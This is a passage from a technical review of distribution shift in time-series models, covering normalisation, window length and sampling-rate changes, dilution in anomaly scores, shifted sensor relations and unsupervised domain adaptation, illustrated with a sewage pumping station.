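Normalisation changes how the inputs look but not what follows from them, so RevIN has nothing to offer against conditional shift. The relation between a window and its horizon can be described by two numbers, the difference between their means in units of the window's standard deviation and the ratio of their standard deviations:

$$\delta = \frac{\mu_y-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_x}.$$

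Shifting and rescaling the window and horizon together does not change $\delta$ or $\lambda$. Berthelier and colleagues confirm this on their data. On Electricity, the distance between the training and test distributions of $(\delta, \lambda)$ was 0.08 for the same customers in a later period and 0.57 for different customers, and both distances were the same with or without instance normalisation. If a process used to return to its old level after a disturbance and now stays at the new one, the windows may look the same as before, and only $\delta$ has changed.

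Zhao and colleagues propose a method, ShifTS, for this kind of shift. They observe that a relation may look unstable because the input window lacks part of the cause. At the pumping station, the pressure over the next five minutes depends on how much sewage arrives during those minutes. If a model's input includes only past inflow, the same window is followed by different pressures on dry and rainy days, although the relation between pressure and inflow at the same moment may be stable.

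ShifTS first applies RevIN, because changing levels would hide any stable relation. During training it then takes the auxiliary variables (inflow, in this example) over both the window and the horizon and cuts them into overlapping slices as long as the horizon. It learns one set of weights for all training examples, giving more weight to slices that are consistently informative about the target and setting below-average weights to zero. The weighted sum of the slices is a series called the surrogate. Part of the surrogate lies in the future, so the backbone learns to predict it from the window alone, and a small network uses this prediction to correct the forecast of the target. The last step restores the level and scale.

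With Crossformer, the squared error on influenza-like illness was 3.705 without any treatment, 0.815 with RevIN and 0.668 with ShifTS. Normalisation therefore accounted for about 95% of the improvement from ShifTS. General-purpose methods for conditional shift, without normalisation, left the error above 2. On exchange rates, the error with ShifTS was 0.470, hardly better than RevIN's 0.475 and worse than SAN's 0.415. Replacing RevIN with SAN inside ShifTS lowered the error to 0.407.

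The gains were larger on datasets where the auxiliary variables were more strongly related to the target during the horizon, which supports the reasoning behind the method. It also limits the method to cases where such variables exist and the backbone can predict them. Another limit is that "stable" here means stable throughout the training data. The relation between flow and pressure in an unworn pump would get a high weight in training and keep it after the pump has worn. Correcting the model then requires data from after the change, which adapters trained after deployment use.

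## Cycles, speeds and events that do not fit the window

Instance normalisation does not help when a process speeds up or slows down. Models built on fixed-length windows are vulnerable to such changes because they learn the length of a cycle, and how far back the relevant readings are, as numbers of time steps.

### A pump cycle longer than the window

Suppose the pumping station logs the level in the sump every eight seconds, so the usual 13-minute cycle takes about 96 readings. The engineers choose an input window of $L = 96$ to hold one cycle. Then the inflow drops by about a third and the cycle stretches to 128 readings, or 17 minutes. The pump still starts and stops at the same marks, so the long-run mean and spread of the level stay the same.

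For simplicity, treat the level as a sine wave with amplitude $A$ and period $P$. The average of $L$ consecutive readings then rises and falls with the same period, and its amplitude is

$$A\,\frac{|\sin(\pi L/P)|}{L\,\sin(\pi/P)}.$$

With $P = 96$ this is zero, because every window holds a full cycle and the highs cancel the lows. With $P = 128$ it is $0.707\,A / (96 \times 0.0245) \approx 0.30\,A$. The window now holds only three quarters of a cycle. Its mean is too low when the missing quarter contains the peak, and too high when it contains the trough. (The real level rises and falls in straight lines, for which the swing is $0.25\,A$.)

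| | Cycle of 96 steps | Cycle of 128 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Window mean minus process mean | 0 | −0.30 *A* to +0.30 *A* |
| Window standard deviation | 0.71 *A* | 0.55 *A* to 0.78 *A* |
| Typical error when copying the reading from 96 steps earlier | 0 | 1.00 *A* |
| Typical error when always forecasting the process mean | 0.71 *A* | 0.71 *A* |

The typical error is the root mean square error. RevIN treats each swing in the window mean as a change in level, although the process mean has not moved. It subtracts up to $0.30\,A$ from the window and adds the same amount to the forecast. The backbone also receives a shape that was absent from training, because every training window contained a whole cycle.

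In the third row of the table, a linear model that learned to copy the reading from 96 steps earlier makes no errors before the change. Afterwards, its forecast is a quarter of a cycle out of step and less accurate than a constant forecast. RevIN does not alter the model's forecast because the model's weights sum to one, so subtracting the window mean and adding it back cancel out.

### How long it takes to tell two periods apart

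A window of 96 steps is also too short to show clearly that the cycle has changed. The discrete Fourier transform splits a window of $L$ steps into components with frequencies $0, 1/L, 2/L$ and so on, in cycles per step. A 96-step cycle matches the component at $1/96$ exactly, but a 128-step cycle has a frequency of $0.75/96$, which lies between $0$ and $1/96$, so its energy spreads over several components. Some of that energy appears at frequency zero, as the swing of the window mean.

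The two cycles differ in frequency by

$$\frac{1}{96}-\frac{1}{128} = \frac{1}{384}.$$

The frequency components of a window of $L$ steps are $1/L$ apart, so the window must be about 384 steps long to put the two cycles into separate components. That is 51 minutes at the station, enough for the pump to complete four cycles at the old pace or three at the new one. Telling periods $P_1$ and $P_2$ apart generally takes a window of about $P_1P_2/|P_2-P_1|$ steps. If the cycle doubles to 192 steps, a window of 192 steps is enough. If it stretches only to 100, the window must be 2,400 steps long, or more than five hours.

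This is a rule of thumb for noisy signals and for signals that may contain both cycles at once. For a single noiseless sine wave around a known mean, three consecutive readings would be enough to find the period, because $x_{t+1} + x_{t-1} = 2\cos(2\pi/P)\,x_t$. But the factor $2\cos(2\pi/P)$ is 1.9957 for a period of 96 and 1.9976 for a period of 128, so an error of a tenth of a percent in the readings hides the difference. A model can do better than the rule only to the extent that it has the shape of the cycle right and the noise is small.

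### When the sampling rate changes

The same fault can occur when nothing at the station has changed. If a technician sets the logger to record every six seconds instead of every eight, a cycle of 768 seconds takes 128 readings instead of 96. The model receives the same numbers as when the pump slowed down. Its 96-step window and a 96-step horizon now each cover 9.6 minutes instead of 12.8.

A changed sampling rate is easier to repair than a changed process because it shows in the timestamps. If the new readings come faster than the old eight-second ones, interpolating them at eight-second intervals restores the old input. A slowdown to eight-second readings is harder to repair because interpolation cannot recover cycles shorter than 16 seconds.

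Most of the evidence on this problem comes from wearable motion sensors, because manufacturers choose different sampling rates. *HALO* (Ding, Zhang and Ouyang, 2026) used 17 public datasets for recognising activities such as walking or climbing stairs. Their rates ranged from 20 to 100 readings a second (Hz), so a four-second window held between 80 and 400 readings. A model built for 80 readings at 20 Hz would receive only 0.8 seconds of movement from a 100 Hz device. The rate can also change on a single device. *A dataset for complex activity recognition* (2020) reports that a smartwatch recording people as they cooked sampled much less often when its battery was low.

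A low sampling rate does little harm if the model was trained at that rate. *EgoCHARM* (2025), which recognises activities from a head-worn motion sensor, reports F1 scores of 0.807 at 15 Hz, 0.802 at 25 Hz and 0.826 at 50 Hz. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and its maximum is 1.

The harm comes from a mismatch between the sampling rates in training and in use. In *A Study on Hyperparameters Configurations for an Efficient Human Activity Recognition System* (2023), a mismatch lowered accuracy more for some users than for others, and mattered less when the test data was sampled at 12.5 Hz or higher. *Advancing Location-Invariant and Device-Agnostic Motion Activity Recognition on Wearable Devices* (2024) tests a correction on a model trained at 25 Hz. It converts the signals to spectrograms, which are images of each frequency's strength over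 time, and then uses image operations to match new data to the training rate. The corrected model did about as well at each rate as a model trained at that rate, so most of the loss seems to come from the mismatch and not from missing information.

If the rates are unknown or keep changing, training can cover several of them. *Smartphone Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition Robust to Different Sampling Rates* (Hasegawa, 2021) adds copies of the training data at lower rates and uses an adversarial network to push the model towards features that do not reveal the sampling rate. *Multi-Frequency Federated Learning for Human Activity Recognition Using Head-Worn Sensors* (2025) trains one model for devices at 3 Hz and 40 Hz. The model reached an F1 score of about 80% at both rates, compared with 66% and 79% for models trained at a single rate. However, the 3 Hz models had only five to seven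 training participants, so part of the gain at 3 Hz probably comes from the extra data.

HALO cuts the signal into patches of a fixed duration, typically 0.75 to 2 seconds. A one-second patch has 50 readings at 50 Hz and 100 at 100 Hz. The network normalises each patch, applies small filters to it and averages the results into a fixed number of values, so the later layers always receive inputs of the same size. One-second patches scored within 1.3 percentage points of the best patch length for each dataset.

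This makes the input size independent of the sampling rate, but the model still partly depends on it. The filters cover three, five or seven readings, so a five-reading filter spans 0.25 seconds at 20 Hz and 0.05 seconds at 100 Hz. The network has to learn from its training data that readings at either rate can show the same movement.

On five datasets not used in training, HALO picked the right activity from 87 labels in 42.0% of cases, compared with 28.3% for MOMENT, a much larger pretrained model for general time series. HALO's handling of sampling rates does not explain the whole lead, because HALO still led in three of four settings when it received the same 20 Hz input as its competitors. On two further datasets with more severe shifts, all models failed without labelled examples.

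Average accuracy over several rates can hide a failure at one of them, so *Practical Wi-Fi-based Motion Recognition Under Variable Traffic Patterns* (2026) reports the variance across rates as well as the mean. The test data are a random subset of the readings, so the intervals between them are irregular, as on a busy network.

### Dilution in long windows

A longer window would reduce many of these problems. For any cycle of about 128 steps, a 512-step window limits the swing of the mean to $0.08\,A$. But a long window can also hide short events, an effect known as dilution. If an anomaly detector averages the squared errors of $D$ sensors over $L$ steps, each squared error has a weight of only $1/(DL)$, so one large error hardly changes the score.

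Its size is easy to estimate if normal errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The average score is then 1, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(DL)}$. A single reading with an error of 10 contributes 100 instead of about 1, which raises the score by $99/(DL)$. Relative to the normal fluctuation of the score, the rise is

$$\frac{99/(DL)}{\sqrt{2/(DL)}} = \frac{99}{\sqrt{2DL}}.$$

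| Sensors | Steps | Weight of one reading | Rise of the score | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 1/96 | 1.03 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 96 | 1/288 | 0.34 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 1/3,072 | 0.03 | 1.3 |
| 52 | 96 | 1/4,992 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

The spike is obvious with three sensors and 32 steps, but indistinguishable from the noise with 1,024 steps, or with 96 steps and the 52 variables of the hydraulic pump mentioned earlier. Measured in standard deviations, the rise shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{DL}$, because averaging also reduces the noise.

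Averaging helps detect a lasting fault. Suppose a fault raises the squared error of all sensors by the same amount for $K$ steps. While the window length $L$ is less than $K$, lengthening the window makes the fault stand out more, in proportion to $\sqrt{L}$. Once $L$ exceeds $K$, the fault stands out less, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. The best window is therefore as long as the fault, so no single length suits both a spike and a slow leak.

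Classifiers have a related problem with short events. In the cooking dataset, one window may contain both washing and cutting in varying proportions, but a classifier usually gives it a single label. At the pumping station, a two-minute blockage fills less than a sixth of a 13-minute window.

A detector can avoid dilution by scoring each window by its largest error instead of its average error. Even among 3,072 normal errors, the largest stays below 4.5 in about 98% of windows, so an error of 10 stands out. However, small but lasting deviations no longer add up. Scoring each reading separately, as the detector described at the start does, also prevents dilution, although training may still minimise an average over the window.

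### Choosing the length from the data

If the right length depends on the process, software might find it. Ermshaus, Schäfer and Leser (2022), in *Window Size Selection In Unsupervised Time Series Analytics*, compared six methods that do this without labels. Most of them look for the dominant period:

- The Fourier method takes the period of the strongest sine wave in the series.
- The autocorrelation method correlates the series with delayed copies of itself and takes the delay with the highest peak.
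- AutoPeriod and RobustPeriod combine these two. The Fourier transform proposes candidates, and the autocorrelation locates them more precisely.
- SuSS looks for a short window whose summary statistics are close to those of the whole series, and returns twice its length.
- Multi-Window-Finder, by Imani, Abdoli and colleagues, in *Multi-Window-Finder*, computes moving averages of many lengths and looks for those that vary least.

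The pump example shows why the last criterion works. While the cycle takes 96 steps, a 96-step moving average is flat. When the cycle lengthens to 128 steps, that average swings by $0.30\,A$ and a 128-step average is flat. A 384-step average is flat in both cases because it covers exactly four 96-step cycles or three 128-step cycles.

Ermshaus and colleagues tested the selected window lengths with several algorithms on three tasks. For anomaly detection, on 250 series with one anomaly each, all six methods performed similarly and, surprisingly, better than lengths chosen by people. AutoPeriod ranked best. For segmentation, which divides a series into regimes, the methods matched the human choices on 83 series, and the Fourier method and SuSS did best. This is encouraging for drifting data, since the period often differed between regimes. All the methods did poorly at finding repeated patterns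 that follow no regular period.

These methods are limited for sensor streams because they choose one window length from a finished record and use only one signal at a time. Ermshaus and colleagues leave continuous selection to future work. According to its documentation, the anomaly detection library dtaianomaly can choose a window size automatically only for univariate series. At the station, the sump level may have a period of 13 minutes and the sewage temperature a period of one day, and the library has no rule for combining them.

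Some detectors avoid choosing a single window length by searching a range of lengths. *Is It Worth It?* (Rewicki, Denzler and Niebling, 2023) tested two of them, MERLIN and MDI, on 250 univariate series. For each length, MERLIN finds the stretch that differs most from its nearest match elsewhere in the record. MDI finds the stretch whose distribution differs most from that of the rest of the record. Classical methods, a group that includes both, generally outperformed the three deep-learning methods tested. But MERLIN and MDI need the complete record, so they suit a review after the event better than live monitoring.

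### Fixed lengths compared with a length for each series

*FourStat* (Hadian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), a reconstruction-based detector for single signals, allows a direct test of how much window length matters. It combines two networks. One transforms the whole window into frequencies, compresses them and converts the result back into a time series, which suits long cycles. The other reconstructs only the last 32 steps, to catch brief deviations. The model adds this reconstruction to the last 32 steps of the first network's output.

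Before training, FourStat can choose a window length for each series. It starts with a long window and trains a small frequency network on it for a fixed, short time. It then halves the window and repeats this down to a minimum length. For each length $w$ it records how far the training error fell relative to its starting value:

$$\Delta(w) = \frac{\mathcal{L}_1(w) - \min_u \mathcal{L}_u(w)}{\mathcal{L}_1(w)+\epsilon},$$

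where $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the error after $u$ updates and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method keeps the shortest window whose $\Delta(w)$ reaches a set threshold. The reasoning is that a network quickly learns a cycle it can see in full, but makes little progress on a fragment. For a series with a period of 1,517 steps, the method chose a window of 3,034, exactly two cycles.

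Hadian and colleagues evaluate detectors with a measure they call Perfect Point. A series has a Perfect Point if some alarm threshold catches every anomaly without flagging a single normal reading. An anomaly counts as caught if at least one of its readings exceeds the threshold. Each of the 311 test series contains exactly one anomaly, so with $s_i$ for the score of reading $i$ and $\mathcal{A}$ for the anomalous readings, the condition is

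$$\max_{i \in \mathcal{A}} s_i > \max_{i \notin \mathcal{A}} s_i.$$

The table gives the number of series with a Perfect Point in three training runs, which differ only in their random seeds:

| Window length | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Share of 311 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 168 | 167 | 170 | 168.3 | 54% |
| 64 | 183 | 184 | 185 | 184.0 | 59% |
| 128 | 185 | 188 | 188 | 187.0 | 60% |
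| 256 | 174 | 177 | 185 | 178.7 | 57% |
| 512 | 175 | 179 | 171 | 175.0 | 56% |
| 1,024 | 145 | 152 | 152 | 149.7 | 48% |
| Chosen per series | 196 | 197 | 195 | 196.0 | 63% |

The best fixed window length was 128 steps. This is consistent with the dominant periods of many series, which Hadian and colleagues put between 32 and 128 steps, because a 128-step window holds at least one cycle of each of these. Choosing a length per series added nine Perfect Points on average, a gain of only 5%, but one that appeared in all three runs. Among anomaly types, the largest gain was for changes of frequency, where the count rose from 8 to 11 out of 14.

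Perfect Point is a poor guide to how a detector would do in operation, because finding the threshold requires knowing where the anomaly is. On series where FourStat had a Perfect Point, Hadian and colleagues also tried common rules that set the threshold from training scores alone. One widely used rule, which models the tail of the scores, had average F1 scores between 0.29 and 0.68, depending on the type of anomaly.

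FourStat also handles only one signal and fixes the window length before training. If the station's cycle lengthens from 96 to 128 steps a month later, the window keeps its old length until someone repeats the search and retrains the model.

### When longer input helps and when it hurts

A longer window helps when the relevant pattern does not fit into the current one. Hadian and colleagues show two such anomalies, a missing peak and a longer pause between two peaks. Any short stretch looks normal in both, and only a window that covers whole cycles reveals the fault. Once a window covers the pattern, further steps add less and less information, while the drawbacks of a longer window keep growing.

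Besides causing dilution, long windows require more training data. A record of 2,000 steps contains 62 disjoint windows of 32 steps, but only one of 1,024. Allowing overlap raises the number of 1,024-step windows to 977, but neighbouring windows are almost identical. The model also has more weights to learn. A linear forecaster with a horizon of 96 has 9,216 weights for a 96-step window and 98,304 for a 1,024-step window. Hadian and colleagues give the loss of distinct training examples as one reason why researchers have avoided long windows.

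A shortage of data could explain their results at 1,024 steps. They required only slightly more than 800 training steps per series, and a series that short cannot fill one 1,024-step window. But dilution would also lower the count, and the experiment did not vary the amount of training data, so it cannot separate the two causes. They also tested a training loss based on the largest error in a window, which should reduce dilution, and found no significant difference from squared error.

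Lowering the sampling rate lets a window cover more time without adding weights to the model. With one reading every 24 seconds, 96 steps cover 38 minutes, or three of the station's original cycles. But this can miss a ten-second spike. *Toward Optimal Sampling Rate Selection and Unbiased Classification* (2026), which recognises animal behaviour from wearable sensors, finds that the best rate differs between behaviours. The method therefore extracts features at several rates and uses a small network to weight them.

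### Different windows for different sensors

With several sensors, even a window of the right length can be in the wrong place. If a pump fault affects the pressure at once and a tank downstream 45 minutes later, a 20-minute window cannot contain both effects. In 2025, Das, Hoffmann and Aiken, in *Flexible Windowing for Correlation-Aware Ranking in Anomalous Environments*, proposed AdaptWin for such cases. It helps engineers find the cause of a failure when they know only roughly when it happened. For each pair of signals, it selects two windows of equal length that may start at different times:

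1. In each signal, find the largest jumps in value and the longest gaps between readings. These are the possible starting points.
2. Derive a minimum window length from the gaps, or use a fixed fraction of the whole period if the readings are regular.
3. Convert both candidate windows to a common sampling rate.
4. Lengthen both windows step by step until the correlation between them stops rising.

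Engineers then rank the signals by their correlation with another signal, such as one that reflects the performance of the whole system. Signals from the faulty part should come near the top.

Das and colleagues tested AdaptWin on data from a particle accelerator with 5,511 signals at rates from 0.1 to 120 Hz, on measurements of the Sun, and on data from the air compressor of a metro train. With rank correlation, 80% of the top 15 accelerator signals were related to the failure, compared with 6% for a fixed window. The gains were smaller for the compressor (40% compared with 10%) and the solar data (20% compared with 6%). When a water cooler failed at the accelerator, AdaptWin raised three water-system signals from ranks 33, 35 and 49 to 12, 18 and 10.

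The comparison favours AdaptWin, however, because the fixed window covered the whole three-hour period, while the anomalies lasted between six minutes and two hours. Part of the gain may come from using shorter windows rather than from placing them separately. Searching for the highest correlation can also produce chance matches between unrelated signals. Das and colleagues consider these rare, but the three datasets contain only 35 failures in total. The method also works offline and needs a rough failure time, so it can only explain alarms that have already been raised.

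### Models that accept any length

Another approach is to build a model whose input length can change without retraining. An early example comes from vehicle testing, where the same manoeuvre can take more or less time. *Multi-Sensor Event Detection using Shape Histograms* (Hassan, Shroff and Agarwal, 2018) plots each event as a curve, measures the distance and angle between every pair of points on it, and counts how many pairs fall into each range of distances and angles. The resulting table is the same size however long the event lasts, so an ordinary classifier can use it. But the method relies on hand-written rules to find where each event starts and ends.

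*STELLA* (Sivaroopan, Zomaya and Thilakarathna, 2026) compresses a window with any number of steps and sensors into 16 vectors, which a language model then uses to recognise the activity. The language model therefore needs the same amount of computation for every window. The method does not determine how long the window should be, and a longer window has to fit into the same 16 vectors.

*ViTs* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gives a plot of the series to a model that can interpret images. It trains the model on plots of 200 steps and can then shrink the time axis of an 800-step series to fit the same width. Unlike averaging groups of four readings, this keeps the height of each peak. But it makes cycles look four times as fast, so the model must recognise patterns at different speeds.

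The model accepts different lengths, but someone still has to choose one. The best length varied between datasets, although the evidence depends on the measure. On monitoring data from web services (KPI), the point-adjusted F1 score, which counts an entire anomaly as found if the detector flags any part of it, was 0.56 with 100 steps and 0.76 with 200. A measure that does not depend on a threshold hardly changed, from 0.617 to 0.611. On the Yahoo dataset, lengths of 50 and 100 gave nearly the same results on both measures.

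Pretrained forecasters such as Chronos-2 and TimesFM accept thousands of steps. A window of 4,096 eight-second readings covers nine hours, or about 43 of the station's original cycles. These models were trained on many series with different periods, so they must infer the cycle length from the window. That should make them less sensitive to a change of speed than a model trained on a single station.

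Even so, the window must contain enough of the new cycle. By the rule above, it takes about 384 steps to tell a 128-step cycle from a 96-step one, and by then more than 90% of the window still contains the old cycle. How quickly the forecast adjusts depends on how heavily the model weights recent readings. Engineers can check this before deployment by stretching the later part of a recording by a third, which turns a 96-step cycle into a 128-step one, and counting the steps until the forecasts are in phase with the pump again.

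## Changed relations between sensors, and transfer to other machines or people

Unlike a change of level, scale or speed, a change in the relation between two sensors may not show up in either sensor's readings alone. Suppose the pumping station has a variable-speed pump. While its speed varies, pressure and flow rise and fall together, along the pipe's curve. If the operators instead fix the speed and regulate the flow with a valve, pressure falls as flow rises, along the pump's curve.

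If two sensor signals are each standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation can still change from 0.9 to −0.9 while each signal keeps the same distribution and pattern over time. A chart of either sensor alone would look the same as before. Instance normalisation rescales each sensor separately and leaves the correlation unchanged, so it neither reveals nor corrects the shift.

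A model of both sensors together reacts strongly. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a pair of readings is, given the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the old data:

$$d^2 = x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared distance is $0.2/0.19 \approx 1.05$ for the reading (1, 1), which was typical before the change, and $3.8/0.19 = 20$ for (1, −1), which is typical now, although each sensor is only one standard deviation from its mean in both readings. Averaged over all readings, the squared distance rises from 2 to about 19. For normally distributed data, an alarm threshold that 1% of the old readings exceeded would flag about half of the new ones. The rest are close enough to zero to fit either relation.

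### Locating the sensor that has shifted

A large distance does not show which sensor is responsible. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, test each sensor given all the others. With $p$ for the reference distribution, $q$ for the recent one and $x_{-j}$ for all readings except the $j$-th, the hypothesis for sensor $j$ is

$$q(x_j \mid x_{-j}) = p(x_j \mid x_{-j}) \quad \text{for all } x_{-j}.$$

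The motivating case is an attacker who replays yesterday's recording of one sensor. The replayed signal has the right distribution but no longer fits the other sensors' readings.

The test fits a density model to the reference data and another to the recent window. It then compares the gradients of their log densities:

$$\gamma_j = \text{average of } \left(\frac{\partial \log \hat p(x)}{\partial x_j} - \frac{\partial \log \hat q(x)}{\partial x_j}\right)^2.$$

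The $j$-th component of the gradient depends only on the conditional distribution of sensor $j$, so one gradient is enough to test every sensor. For normal distributions with mean zero, the gradient is $-\Sigma^{-1}x$, which makes the statistic easy to compute. In the example with two sensors, $\gamma$ is about 90 for both, so the test cannot identify which one changed. Adding a third sensor makes this possible. If all pairwise correlations among three sensors were 0.9 and the first sensor then flips its sign, $\gamma$ is about 157 for the first and 41 for each of the others.

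Kulinski and colleagues set the alarm thresholds by resampling the pooled data, using a significance level of 5% divided by the number of sensors. After an alarm, the method flags the sensors with the largest statistics. In their experiments, they assume that the number of compromised sensors is known.

In simulations with 25 sensors, one of which lost its relation to the rest, the best version of the test had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.96 when the mutual information between that sensor and the others was 0.2. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of cases found. For two normally distributed sensors, a mutual information of 0.2, calculated with natural logarithms, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57. At a mutual information of 0.01, recall fell to 0.13. Tests of each sensor's own distribution had a recall of zero throughout.

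For streams, the test slides a window forward 50 readings at a time. The table gives the results for three compromised sensors in a network where each sensor depends directly on its neighbours in a grid:

| Window (readings) | Precision of alarms | Recall of alarms | Delay (readings) | Precision in naming sensors | Recall in naming sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 83 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
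| 400 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 117 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 600 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 133 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 800 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 150 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 133 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

Longer windows identify the responsible sensors better, up to about 600 readings, but produce more false alarms. In a randomly connected network, longer windows did not improve identification. The delay grows less than one might expect, since even the window of 1,000 readings triggers an alarm when only about 13% of its readings come from after the attack.

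These simulated readings were independent over time, and the method did much worse on real recordings of household energy use, gas sensors and COVID-19 deaths. With the recordings in their original order, the ordinary thresholds led to an alarm every time because the data drift naturally. Kulinski and colleagues then derived thresholds from contiguous stretches of past data to allow for this drift. Recall fell to 9% on the energy data, 2% on the gas data and zero on the COVID-19 data, compared with 83% to 100% when the time order was shuffled. A more flexible density model raised recall on the unshuffled energy data to 63%, but found the right sensor in only 4% of cases. The test therefore needs a model of normal drift before it can locate a shift in a drifting process.

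Finding a shifted sensor also doesn't show whether the shift makes a model less accurate. *Going Beyond Static* (Liu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) attributes a classifier's lost accuracy to properties of the data. It summarises the series by 17 measures, such as trend, dominant frequency and the variability of the covariance between series. To assess one property, it compares the model's error in the old and new populations while holding the distribution of all other properties equal. This requires labels from the new population, though fewer than training a new model would.

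### Separate and joint models

A forecaster can predict each sensor from its own past or use all sensors for every prediction. Which of the two a shift harms depends on the shift. Suppose sensor B's next reading has a correlation of 0.9 with sensor A's latest one, and B's own past is no help. A joint model forecasts 0.9 times A's latest reading. A separate model can only forecast B's mean, which is zero. Their typical (root mean square) errors for B, in standard deviations, are:

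| Change | Joint model | Separate model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Correlation turns to −0.9 | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| Only A reads 2 higher | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| Only B reads 2 higher | 2.05 | 2.24 |
| Both read 2 higher | 0.48 | 2.24 |

The joint model forecasts far better than the separate model while the relation between the sensors holds, but far worse once it reverses. A fault in sensor A also affects the joint model's forecast for B, but not the separate model's. If both signals rise together roughly as the old relation predicts, the joint model's forecasts hardly get worse. Instance normalisation removes the added error from all three changes of level once the new level fills the window.

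In anomaly detection, the separate approach has the opposite weakness. It raises no alarm when only the relation breaks, as the zero recall of the single-sensor tests above shows. (Benchmarks rarely expose this, because most of their anomalies are visible in one sensor.)

Hoyez, Mirbach and colleagues, in *Which Time Series Domain Shifts can Neural Networks Adapt to?*, provide evidence that changed relations harm joint models. They simulated a chemical reaction and trained a classifier to recognise its temperature range from several signals. They then changed how strongly the reaction responds to temperature relative to gas velocity. Accuracy fell as this relation moved away from the one in training. The experiment includes no separate models, so it does not show whether the advantages of joint models outweigh the risks on real machines. Engineers can check this on their own data by running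 both kinds of model. If the joint model's error rises above the separate model's, a relation has probably changed or an input sensor has failed.

### Adapting to a machine without labels

Relations between sensors also differ from one machine to another. Suppose an operator has labelled faults from one pumping station but only unlabelled recordings from another. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a model on both, with the first station as the source domain and the second as the target domain. It usually assumes that the distribution of windows differs between the stations but that a given window would have the same label at either station.

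Ragab, Eldele and colleagues (2022), in *ADATIME*, describe the usual recipe. A network converts each window into a list of numbers, called features, and training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(\text{labelled source}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\text{source features}, \text{target features}).$$

The alignment loss penalises differences between the two sets of features. Some methods compute it as a statistical distance. Adversarial methods train a second network to predict which domain a feature comes from, and train the network that produces the features to make them impossible to classify by domain.

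A common statistical distance is CORAL, which compares the covariance matrices $C^s$ and $C^t$ of $f$ features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4f^2}\,\lVert C^s - C^t \rVert_F^2,$$

where the double bars with the index $F$ stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. With the two standardised sensors as features, the matrices differ by 1.8 in both off-diagonal entries, so the loss is $6.48/16 \approx 0.41$. Comparing only means and variances would give zero.

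**SEA** applies such comparisons to individual sensors and their relations. Wang, Xu and colleagues, in *SEnsor Alignment for Multivariate Time-Series Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, argue that earlier methods merged all sensors into one set of features before aligning them, which can leave a single sensor badly matched. Their method works as follows:

1. Cut each window into short patches.
2. Build a graph for each patch, with sensors as nodes and learned weights between them as relations.
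3. Pass information between related sensors within each patch, then follow each sensor from patch to patch with a recurrent network.
4. Train on the source labels while aligning three things: the average relation between every pair of sensors, the features of each sensor, and the features of the whole window.

SEA aligns the sensors' features by pulling each sensor's features towards those of its counterpart in the other domain and away from those of the other sensors there. For example, the features of a flow sensor at one station should be more similar to those of the flow sensor at the other station than to those of the pressure sensor there.

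The same group's extension, *SEA++* (2023), compares covariances instead of averages and aligns the domains patch by patch, with more weight on patches that differ more. This suits relations that change within a window. (The printed formula for aligning sensor features has the wrong sign and would push matching sensors apart, contrary to the description.)

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on simulated aircraft engines with 14 sensors and on people wearing 110 sensors. The engine task was to predict the remaining life, and the four domains differed in operating conditions and types of fault. The other task was to recognise whether a person was sitting, standing, walking or lying, with each of four people as a domain. Every method used the same underlying network:

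| Method | Engines: error | People: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.96 | 65.3% |
| CORAL on the whole window | 25.85 | 80.5% |
| CoDATS (adversarial, whole window) | 20.99 | 83.3% |
| SEA | 19.56 | 85.4% |
| SEA++ | 19.08 | 88.3% |
| Trained on target labels | 13.32 | 96.0% |

SEA++ closed about two thirds of the gap between no adaptation and training on target labels for the engines, and three quarters for the people. CoDATS, which does not align individual sensors, closed more than half of the gap in both cases, so most of the improvement does not require that alignment. For the engines, SEA++ improved on CoDATS by 9%. The paper reports a gain of 11.4% over the best earlier method, but that figure compares SEA++ with SDAT, which performed worse than CoDATS.

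The engine results also depend on the experimental set-up. The original SEA experiments varied the window length between pairs of domains, for example using 72 steps for one pair and 45 for another, and SEA's error was 21% lower than SDAT's. With 60 steps throughout and twice as many passes over the training data, the advantage shrank to 9%, mainly because SDAT improved.

Aligning relations is risky when the relations themselves indicate the fault. If the second station has many worn pumps, its average relation between pressure and flow will differ from the first station's, and the alignment loss will reduce the network's sensitivity to that difference. The method is safest when both sites have a similar mix of healthy and faulty machines.

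Hoyez and colleagues tested four other adaptation methods on their simulated reaction, and all lost accuracy more slowly than the unadapted classifier as the relation changed. RAINCOAT, which uses frequency features, did best when the relation or the delay between input and output changed, but AdvSKM did better with added noise. The inputs were periodic, with a regularity few real machines have, so a delay of nearly a full period resembled no delay, and accuracy recovered at delays beyond 14 steps.

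In *Time Series Domain Adaptation Via Latent Invariant Causal Mechanism*, Cai and colleagues (2025) align a hidden causal structure instead of relations between the sensors themselves. They report a general improvement across eight classification and forecasting benchmarks.

### Preparing for machines not yet seen

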